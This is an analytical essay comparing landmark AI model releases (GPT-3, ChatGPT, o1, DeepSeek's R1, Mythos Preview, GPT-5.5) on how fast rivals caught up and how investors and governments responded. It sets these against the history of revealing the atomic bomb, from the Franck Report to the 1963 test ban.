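Meta was also spending heavily on AI before ChatGPT, but mostly for purposes other than generative AI. A Reuters investigation carried by Cyprus Mail (2023) found that it had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in 2022 and was redesigning its data centres to hold them. Four people familiar with the work said Meta did not prioritise generative AI products until after ChatGPT came out. Even in February 2023, its finance chief said "basically all" of its AI capacity was going towards advertising, feeds and short videos.

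Later that month Mark Zuckerberg announced a new top-level group to "turbocharge" Meta's work on generative AI, according to Barinka's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* (2023). A spokesperson told Reuters that teams had been building such products for more than a year, but confirmed the work had sped up since ChatGPT came out. By January 2024, Meta had launched a commercial version of its Llama language model, according to The Star's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by building chip arsenal, consolidating teams* (2024).

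Hao describes a similar change in China, where companies became enthusiastic about funding very large models only after ChatGPT convinced them they could earn the money back.

### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and it published charts of how performance improved as the model spent longer on a problem. But it gave few details of the training and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked but had to work out the training method themselves.

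DeepSeek showed an early version of its reasoning model about ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat the full version of o1, released in December, on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. R1 solved 65.9% of a frequently updated set of coding problems, compared with o1's 63.4%. These results are close enough to call the models comparable, though developers choose which tests to publish, and a model that does well on benchmarks can disappoint in ordinary use.

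OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had caught up by copying. It told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had used distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) noted that David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details. A few days earlier, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had attributed DeepSeek's success to its own new ideas and other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur.

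The outside evidence mostly supports LeCun. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes the researcher Lewis Tunstall, who couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But other labs had tried to replicate R1, and their results suggested to him that DeepSeek's method was good enough to work without those examples. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had also published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI's release may have persuaded DeepSeek to push harder on reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek was already working on it.

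DeepSeek then disclosed much more than OpenAI had, publishing R1's parameters and describing how it had trained the model. Other researchers began applying its methods to their own models.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

OpenAI had finished pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, for GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it did not build the model in response. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported in late March 2026 that OpenAI had completed pretraining of a model code-named Spud and expected to have it ready within weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 about 16 days later.

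GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at the simulated network attack that Britain's AI Security Institute had used to test Mythos, which succeeded in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A difference of one success in ten attempts is very weak evidence that the models differ in ability.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave updated results. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. Anthropic therefore probably had a real lead in hacking, but a small one by the standards of a government trying to prepare.

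These tests don't compare the models' general abilities. A stricter comparison might use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had previewed by mid-July. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* calls it comparable to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and says only users selected by the US government could try it at first.

The announcement may have had more effect on who could use OpenAI's models. OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, before Mythos. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic limited Mythos to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who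 gets to defend themselves". It didn't name Anthropic, but the contrast with Anthropic's approach was clear.

OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, for people who protect critical infrastructure. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The public could already use GPT-5.5, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's restraint thus kept Mythos from most people but delayed their access to similar abilities by only about two weeks, except for any that OpenAI's safeguards blocked.

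### How long did rivals take?

| Release | Comparable model | Months | What counts as comparable | How certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 | Better performance | Fairly certain, but DeepMind announced Gopher only in December 2021, 18 months after GPT-3 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 | A deliberate copy with about equal performance | Most certain; Meta stated its aim |
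| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google's Bard, 6 February 2023 | 2 | A chatbot meant for the general public | Date certain; equal quality doubtful |
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | 4 | Similar scores to the full o1 | Moderately certain; DeepSeek ran the tests, and the full o1 was only six weeks old |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, late April 2026 | 0.5 | Similar results in British hacking tests | Uncertain; few attempts, and a newer Mythos did better |

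The intervals are rough lead times, not measures of acceleration. A very short interval suggests that the rival had already started, since nobody can train a frontier model from scratch in two weeks. The intervals also understate the leader's advantage, because developers finish models before announcing them. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks when the company announced it.

The gaps seem to be getting shorter, but the table is weak evidence of a trend because the meaning of "comparable" changes from row to row. The Mythos figure is still a problem for the strategy of warning governments by reaching a capability first, because Trump took eight weeks to sign an order on testing such models, and by then two companies had them.

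### Technical results and threats to business

After GPT-3 came out, researchers at rival companies asked for more computing power, and their executives mostly refused. But within months of ChatGPT's release, executives at the same firms reorganised their companies. The executives seem to have cared more about losing customers to a language model than about what one could do.

OpenAI reacted in the same way when it risked losing its own customers. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Goldman reports that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users that October. Altman also promised a new reasoning model within a week, which OpenAI must have nearly finished by then. Competition can quickly change a company's priorities, but it can only speed up the release of models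 that are already well advanced.

The comparison between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is imperfect. Outside developers could use GPT-3, so it was a product as well as a research result. Executives also had two and a half years to get used to the idea of scaling before ChatGPT came out. The essayist Gwern describes how researchers who had once dismissed GPT-3's results soon called them obvious, while several organisations built their own versions. ChatGPT might have had less effect if Google and Meta had not already employed people who knew how to train large models and wanted to.

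This gives a developer who wants to alert governments a reason to prefer a private briefing to a public release. Officials can see a model's abilities without competitors learning whether the public would buy it. ChatGPT, which was released publicly, did more than any earlier model to get governments' attention, but it also did the most to mobilise rival companies.

Rivals may need less persuading now than in 2020, because the leading companies are all committed to scaling. A technical result that their executives would have ignored then might get an immediate response today. The release of Mythos doesn't show whether rivals now respond faster, because GPT-5.5 was already so far along. However, shortages limit how much any lab can speed up, including a rival trying to catch up. Pichai said in the interview reported by PPC Land that memory chips and other parts were scarce enough to restrict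 how far any one lab could get ahead.

In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from court records, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI released no such model for more than two years, so the idea went untested. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched two months after the email, had the opposite effect on Google and Meta.

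## How did investors respond to landmark releases?

In April 2019, two months after OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, a few of its researchers flew to Seattle to show Bill Gates an enlarged version. Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI. Hao reports that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, chief technology officer Kevin Scott and other executives were already in favour, and that Gates, the company's co-founder, was the only holdout.

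OpenAI's earlier showpieces, including a system that played the video game Dota 2 and a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, had not impressed Gates. He wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. GPT-2 could summarise a little and answer some questions, but it couldn't grasp scientific ideas. Hao writes that the researchers hoped a larger model, trained on tasks closer to what Gates wanted, would at least make him neutral, and that it swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion, which Kahn (2019) called "a huge war chest" in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

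When Gates saw the enlarged model, the public could download only the smallest version of GPT-2. OpenAI was warning the public about a technology while using a stronger version of it to win over an investor. The two uses are compatible because a model that writes convincing text is useful to propagandists and office workers for much the same reason. But the investment also sped up development, since as part of it Microsoft supplied the supercomputer that Amodei wanted for GPT-3.

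Microsoft had other reasons to invest. In a four-page email to Nadella and Gates in 2019, Scott wrote that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). The company also wanted to promote Azure, its cloud-computing business. Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft’s CEO Over OpenAI Investment* reports that Gates warned Nadella about the risk. This is compatible with Hao's version, because Gates could have dropped his objection and still expected Microsoft to lose the money.

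The episode complicates the case for demonstrating models in private. A private briefing keeps some information from rivals, but a company that can show officials an unreleased model can also show it to investors.

### Funding after ChatGPT

In January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, which news organisations put at $10 billion. Fortune described an "investor frenzy" that had given OpenAI a reported valuation of $29 billion. The release doesn't fully explain the deal, because the two companies were already negotiating in October 2022, but it may have improved OpenAI's terms or made the decision easier for Microsoft.

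The effect on the rest of the industry is clearer. Stanford HAI's 2024 index put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, while private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly, to about $96 billion. So at first ChatGPT seems to have moved money towards companies building or using models like it, without increasing the total. This shift still matters for acceleration, because a start-up that trains language models does more to bring forward the next frontier model than one that uses AI to inspect factory parts.

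A warning based on theory, like one based on a chart, can interest investors even without a demonstration. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard argued in a mathematical paper that AI models needed far more parameters than people had thought. According to GeekWire, the paper helped convince Nadella and other Microsoft leaders to spend billions more on AI infrastructure. Microsoft and OpenAI both used the resulting data centres.

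### What share prices can show

Deals take months to negotiate, so it is hard to tell which piece of news prompted them, but share prices react within hours or days. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a particular piece of news on a share price from the effect of the general market.

They first look at how a share usually moves with the market. If it tends to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%, its beta is 1.5. They then subtract the movement that the market would explain:

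abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

Suppose the market rises 2% on the day of an announcement and this share rises 5%. The market accounts for 3 points of the share's rise, which leaves an abnormal return of 2%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the total effect, as long as no other important news affected the company during those days.

The best-known event study of ChatGPT looked at companies that might use the technology. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to assess whether ChatGPT, or software built on it, could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks that make up 923 American occupations. The study combined the results with data on companies' employees to calculate an exposure score for each of 2,518 listed US companies. IBM and Intuit scored high, while Starbucks and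 Walmart scored low.

They then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared share prices from 30 November to 14 December 2022. Adjusted for the market, the most exposed group's returns beat the least exposed group's by 0.44 percentage points a day, or almost 5% over the two weeks. The gap showed no clear trend beforehand and didn't close in the following three months. The result was similar when they left out technology companies.

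Investors therefore decided within two weeks that ChatGPT would change the value of ordinary businesses. The study's evidence suggests this was mainly because it would let businesses replace some of their workers' labour. The 5% figure is the difference between two groups of companies, not a rise in the whole stock market. It is also little evidence of funding for AI developers. IBM's shareholders were not funding GPT-4, and although a higher share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise money, the company gets none until it sells new shares.

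Eisfeldt and colleagues couldn't repeat the exercise for GPT-4. Shares in the most exposed companies outperformed again in early March 2023, but investors already knew a new model was coming, so the news didn't arrive on a single day. Most frontier releases now have this problem, because developers hint at, preview or leak them.

Another event study, *A trillion dollars race*, covered US-listed companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023. It found significant abnormal returns, with consistent gains for information technology and greater risks for finance and energy. But companies choose when to mention ChatGPT, so the returns partly reflect the companies' own announcements rather than OpenAI's.

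The evidence for companies that supply or build AI is mostly simple price rises. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Nvidia had gained 150% since ChatGPT's release and Meta 142%. ChatGPT probably caused much of Nvidia's rise, because Nvidia made the chips that developers needed. Meta was also recovering from a long slump, and comparing two prices months apart can't show how much of its gain came from that recovery and how much from enthusiasm about AI.

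### Nvidia's fall after R1

A landmark release can also lead investors to sell. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors worried that if a Chinese lab could train a strong model so cheaply, developers would need fewer expensive chips.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.5% that day. If Nvidia usually moved twice as far as the market, the market's drop would account for about 3 percentage points of Nvidia's fall, leaving an abnormal return of around −14%. This rough calculation probably understates the effect, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and pulled it down.

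R1 had been available for a week when investors reacted, and DeepSeek had published its low training cost in December with an earlier model. Like governments, which had ignored GPT-3 but noticed ChatGPT, investors seem to have responded more to the sudden attention than to new facts. They also changed their minds. Nvidia's shares rose the next day by about half the percentage they had fallen, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. The largest technology companies kept their plans to spend heavily on data centres.

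### Anthropic before and after Mythos

Anthropic raised money two months before it announced Mythos Preview, seven weeks after the announcement, and in November, when it first sold shares to the public. In the table, the annual sales rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and the last column is the company's value divided by that rate.

| 2026 | Raised | Value of company | Annual sales rate | Value per dollar of sales |
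|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| 28 May | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| 19 November | $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion | About $67 billion | $22 |

The February figures come from Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) and the May figures from Anthropic's announcement. The November sales rate is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion reported in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing Anthropic had to make before selling shares. The November valuation is an estimate based on the final share price.

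By May, Anthropic's value had risen to two and a half times its February level. Its sales rate more than tripled over the same period, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales after Mythos than before it. Mythos can't have contributed much to those sales, because few organisations had access and much of their use was free. The rise in value is therefore weak evidence that investors rewarded Anthropic for building a frightening model.

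When Anthropic (2026) announced the May round, it wrote about customers' demand for Claude and didn't mention Mythos. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion. Investors may still have valued Mythos as a sign of what Anthropic could sell later. Without it, they might have paid even less per dollar of sales, since fast-growing companies often get cheaper by this measure as they get bigger. But the figures aren't evidence that Mythos was the main attraction.

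Anthropic (2026) filed publicly for its share offering on 26 October, without giving a share price. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that by 11 November the company hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion by selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC had signed up as major investors. All three also earn money when AI companies buy more computing power, so they had an interest in Anthropic's growth beyond the return on its shares.

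Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to charge $83 a share and sell more shares than planned. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO, and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when worries about AI pushed the main American indexes to seven-month lows. By then Anthropic had released several newer models, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. With so much later news affecting the share price, the effect of an April announcement would be hard to detect.

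Mowshowitz calculated that before the share sale Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, and suppliers are more willing to build data centres for a customer with large cash reserves. Investors' money may therefore speed up AI development even before Anthropic spends it.

### Did demonstrations mainly attract capital?

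Critics of building more capable models to warn policymakers say the models mainly attracted money and rivals. Investors' responses varied by release.

| Release | Investors | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Microsoft's $1 billion after five months | Meetings and testimony, but no known change of policy |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Share prices moved within two weeks; Microsoft's larger investment within eight | US executive order after eleven months, revoked in January 2025 |
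| R1, January 2025 | Nvidia's record fall after a week, reversed within months | Trump's "wake-up call" remarks the same day; policy direction already set |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's $65 billion round after seven weeks | Bank regulators acted the same day; US executive order after eight weeks |

Investors responded much faster than governments after ChatGPT. A few executives can approve an investment, while a government has to consult agencies, allies and opponents. But after Mythos, American officials moved about as quickly as Anthropic's investors, perhaps because the officials had more practice and a narrower problem.

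Investors also committed far more money than governments did. Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million in April 2023, which was generous for a new public body but only about one-eightieth of what Microsoft was reportedly investing in OpenAI. Money is a poor measure of government action, though. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive cost almost nothing but led Anthropic to suspend two of its best models.

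Investors' responses lasted somewhat longer than policymakers' responses. The data centres that Microsoft paid for kept running after the excitement about ChatGPT faded, whereas Biden's order ended with his presidency. But the government testing institutes survived, and the fall in Nvidia's share price shows that investors can change course faster than any legislature.

The timing of investments doesn't show how much money the demonstrations themselves attracted. ChatGPT was also a product that reached 100 million users in two months, and investors might have cared only about that growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold a year for three years before the February round, so investors had ample reason to buy its shares even without Mythos. The record of responses is also lopsided, because companies announce the money they raise but not the investors who watched a demonstration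 and declined, and governments may keep their most serious preparations secret.

Revenue complicates the comparison between investors and policymakers least for GPT-2, because OpenAI had no language model on sale in the spring of 2019. Gates had doubts, but he stopped opposing a billion-dollar investment after seeing a larger model. No official is known to have changed a policy after seeing GPT-2. This contrast supports the critics, but it rests on one journalist's account of one investor, who saw a stronger model than the public did, in a demonstration designed to win him over.

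## Did showing the atomic bomb bring international control?

In the summer of 1945, before the first atomic explosion, the scientists building the bomb for the United States were arguing about how to reveal it. Several hoped that seeing the weapon would persuade governments to put it under international control. The United States did show the bomb, first by dropping it on two Japanese cities and then by testing it in front of foreign observers. By 1949 the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and no agreement controlled either country's weapons.

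### The argument about how to reveal it

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, completed a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding the first bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use", and offer to give it up if others accepted supervision.

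They reasoned that scientists abroad already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect America for only a few years. Having more bombs wouldn't make it safe either, because an outgunned rival would be tempted to strike first. They concluded that America needed an international agreement, and that the main obstacle to one was mistrust. If the United States secretly built the bomb and dropped it on a city without warning, other governments would find it hard to believe that it wanted the weapon abolished.

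Franck and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice for the case where international control was unlikely. A country that expected an arms race should put off any demonstration of the bomb, they argued, because the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first one. Until then, rivals would join in "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that the bomb worked. The exception was if the public wouldn't support further work without a demonstration, because America could then lose its lead by waiting. Whether to show the bomb therefore depended on how likely an agreement was, and physicists had no special knowledge of that.

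James Franck took the report to Washington, where an official told him falsely that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was out of town. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023), the Army seized and classified the report, and neither Stimson nor the president ever saw it. But the idea of a demonstration reached the Scientific Panel, four physicists who advised the officials deciding how to use the bomb. The panel replied on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Five days later the officials agreed with the panel, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

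Even if the panel was right about Japan, that didn't refute the Chicago scientists, who mainly wanted an agreement after the war. A blast on an empty island might have left Japanese generals unmoved and still impressed diplomats in Moscow. The officials' other objection also concerned the war. Time's *LEAST ABHORRENT CHOICE* recounts Stimson's later explanation that they feared the bomb might be a dud, which would have damaged the effort to get Japan to surrender.

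The panel wanted the United States to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask how they could cooperate. President Truman ignored this advice where it mattered most, dodging the issue when he met Stalin at Potsdam in July, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The panel also reported that some scientists expected military use to improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon, and its members leaned towards that view.

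Edward Teller, later a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, held a stark version of this view. When Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, asked him to oppose the immediate use of the bomb, Teller refused in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945). He thought that no agreement could outlaw a decisive weapon, and that the only hope was to tell the public what the bomb could do, so people would see they couldn't survive another war. He wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for getting this across.

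James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser on the bomb, apparently agreed. His biographer Jennet Conant writes in *From Triumph to Terror* that he argued for using the bomb in combat mainly to prove its "devastating strength", so that countries would see that war had become too destructive. In public he stressed the military reasons for the bombing, though he may well have believed both arguments. In 1947 he drew on an article by Stimson to explain those reasons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War*.

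These men built the bomb for reasons other than the hope of teaching the world a lesson. The project began because they feared that Germany would get one first. Teller told Szilard that he had worked on it because the problems interested him. In a farewell speech published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design, listed several nobler reasons that people gave and said he had probably used them all himself. But he thought the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity", because a scientist can't stop such a thing.

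Nobody planned a demonstration properly either, so officials were comparing a detailed military operation with little more than a suggestion. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, points out that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into showing how a harmless explosion might end the war. Decades later, Teller decided that this had been their real failure, and that they should have given Truman a detailed plan for a demonstration over Tokyo.

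### From Hiroshima to the Baruch Plan

Governments began seriously discussing international control within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In November the United States, Britain and Canada called for "international action" to prevent destructive uses of atomic energy, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission to study the problem.

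An earlier forecast had achieved much less. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race and urged them to approach the Soviet Union, but Churchill said Bohr was close to committing a crime. This supports the idea that governments respond to a working system when they won't respond to a prediction. But secrecy exaggerates the contrast, because hardly anyone in government knew about the bomb before Hiroshima.

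In September 1945, after the bomb had been used, about 70% of Americans surveyed also didn't want to share its secret with other countries, although 90% thought America couldn't keep the secret for long.

Oppenheimer largely drafted the most detailed American plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which the State Department completed in March 1946 and which is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It held that a mere promise to outlaw atomic warfare offered "little hope" of security. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, which would be spread across several countries so that none gained too much if the system collapsed. Countries could still have power stations, using fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs, though this treatment later proved unreliable. The United States would hand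 over its bombs only at the end of the process, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN commission in June. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". His plan would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans could then have withdrawn, knowing much more about the Soviet programme and having given up very little.

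Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would set its own penalties for breaking the rules, and the veto would stay. Since only America had any bombs, it would have disarmed first. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

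### Two more bombs at Bikini

During these negotiations, the American army and navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, on 1 and 25 July 1946. The first test came less than two weeks after Gromyko presented his plan. The army and navy had gathered more than 90 ships as targets and invited foreign observers, including Soviets.

In some ways this was the demonstration that Franck and colleagues had wanted, in a remote place with other countries watching. But they had wanted America to combine the explosion with an offer to renounce the weapon, whereas the armed services wanted to find out what atomic bombs did to ships. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as an example of rivalry between the services, each trying to secure a role in atomic warfare. That spring, Oppenheimer had told Truman that a purely military test was inappropriate while America was drawing up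 plans to eliminate the weapon. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, commented that the first explosion had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament.

The tests didn't frighten Americans much either. The first bomb missed its aiming point and sank only five ships. William Laurence, the New York Times reporter who had covered the bomb from the beginning, came home to find that people's awe had turned to relief. The second explosion, under water, drenched the fleet in radioactive spray that sailors couldn't scrub off. The contamination was a better reason for worry, but people watching from a distance or on film couldn't see the radiation.

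### Did the demonstrations help or hurt?

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems could have made the talks fail. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Europe and Iran. Stalin would have seen inspections strict enough to reassure the Americans as spying on his defences. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for years and saw little reason to give it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

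On this account, showing the bomb differently would probably not have produced an agreement. Others put more weight on how America revealed it. An essay on Stimson from History News Network argues that using the bomb without warning, and without consulting Moscow about control, helped fuel the arms race. Szilard (1947), in *Letter to Stalin*, also thought the way America used the bomb had made a settlement harder. The surprise may have deepened Soviet mistrust, but a desert test would have revealed the same weapon, and there's little reason to think Stalin would have wanted it less.

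There is better evidence that Hiroshima sped up the Soviet programme. Soviet physicists had begun work during the war, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *James Hershberg's Interview*, the historian says that this effort was low-key until Stalin gathered his advisers within a couple of weeks of Hiroshima, told them that "the equilibrium has been destroyed", and demanded a bomb as soon as possible. Stalin had therefore already decided to pursue a bomb before Hiroshima, but he made it a higher priority afterwards. Britain also restarted its own project.

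The Americans then helped their rivals by explaining what they had done. Days after the bombing, they published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that gave citizens the facts, as Teller had hoped. Conant had argued for publishing it so that the public could debate atomic energy sensibly, and told Stimson that Time magazine could soon discover its contents anyway. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, and it proved useful to the scientists building the Soviet bomb.

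The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. In 1944, Conant and Vannevar Bush, another leading science adviser, had estimated that rivals could catch up within about four years, and Franck and colleagues had given a similar figure. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty years, and many officials believed him because he had access to the most secrets. Seeing the bomb's power did not help them judge how long the American monopoly would last.

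### The 1952 proposal to wait

After the Soviet test, American scientists argued about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Conant had wanted to show the world the atomic bomb, but he opposed building the hydrogen bomb because of the "extreme danger to mankind", according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Historical Objections from Scientists Working on the First Bomb*. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

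As the first hydrogen bomb test approached in 1952, a State Department panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer and with Bush among its members, advised the government to postpone it and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test such a bomb. Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's reply in favour of military use in 1945, but he now wanted to hold back a demonstration for the sake of an agreement.

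The proposal addressed the inspection problem that had troubled the Baruch Plan. A country couldn't rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and others could detect such a large explosion from far away. A test ban would therefore largely enforce itself, without foreign inspectors in Soviet factories. But the ban had to come before the first test, because Moscow would hardly agree to forgo a weapon that America had already shown to work. The test was also due within days of a presidential election, so Truman would make an almost irreversible choice for his successor. Meanwhile, America could continue its research and rely on its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs.

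Truman's officials rejected the idea. They suspected the Soviet Union was working on its own hydrogen bomb and didn't want to lose time. The ships and scientists were already in the Pacific, and bad weather could have turned a short postponement into a long one. At a meeting in October, Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, said they should forget the idea and destroy any papers about it. The device exploded on 1 November, local time, three days before the election, with about 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

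An American offer of restraint might well have failed. Soviet scientists had been working on hydrogen bombs since the 1940s, and in August 1953 they tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But Stalin died four months after the American test, and his successors might have answered differently.

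Waiting a few months for the new president would also have used up only a small part of the Americans' three-year lead, because the Soviet Union didn't test a hydrogen bomb of comparable design until November 1955. The Americans couldn't have known that in 1952, though, and they had badly underestimated Soviet progress the last time they estimated it.

### Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested another hydrogen bomb at Bikini, code-named Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

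Bravo alarmed people more than the 1946 tests had, though nobody had meant it as a warning. Japanese shoppers worried about contaminated tuna, and by the following year campaigners in Japan had collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing about a month after the explosion. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from fallout in milk and children's teeth, which gave parents thousands of miles from the Pacific a personal reason to object. The National Institute for Public Policy links the growth of the disarmament movement to the hydrogen bomb and the global spread of fallout.

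Governments were slow to respond. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They did so partly because of public pressure, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both superpowers, who hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb.

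The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. It greatly reduced fallout, which had upset people most, but both countries kept developing new weapons. A government could satisfy worried parents without giving up any of its bombs.

Hiroshima was both a display of power and a visible catastrophe, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to later restraint. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, citing a book by McGeorge Bundy, describes how Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained in February 1953 about moral inhibitions against using the atomic bomb and wanted to "break down this false distinction" between it and other weapons. The destruction of two cities probably helped create those inhibitions, much as fallout helped bring about the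 test ban.

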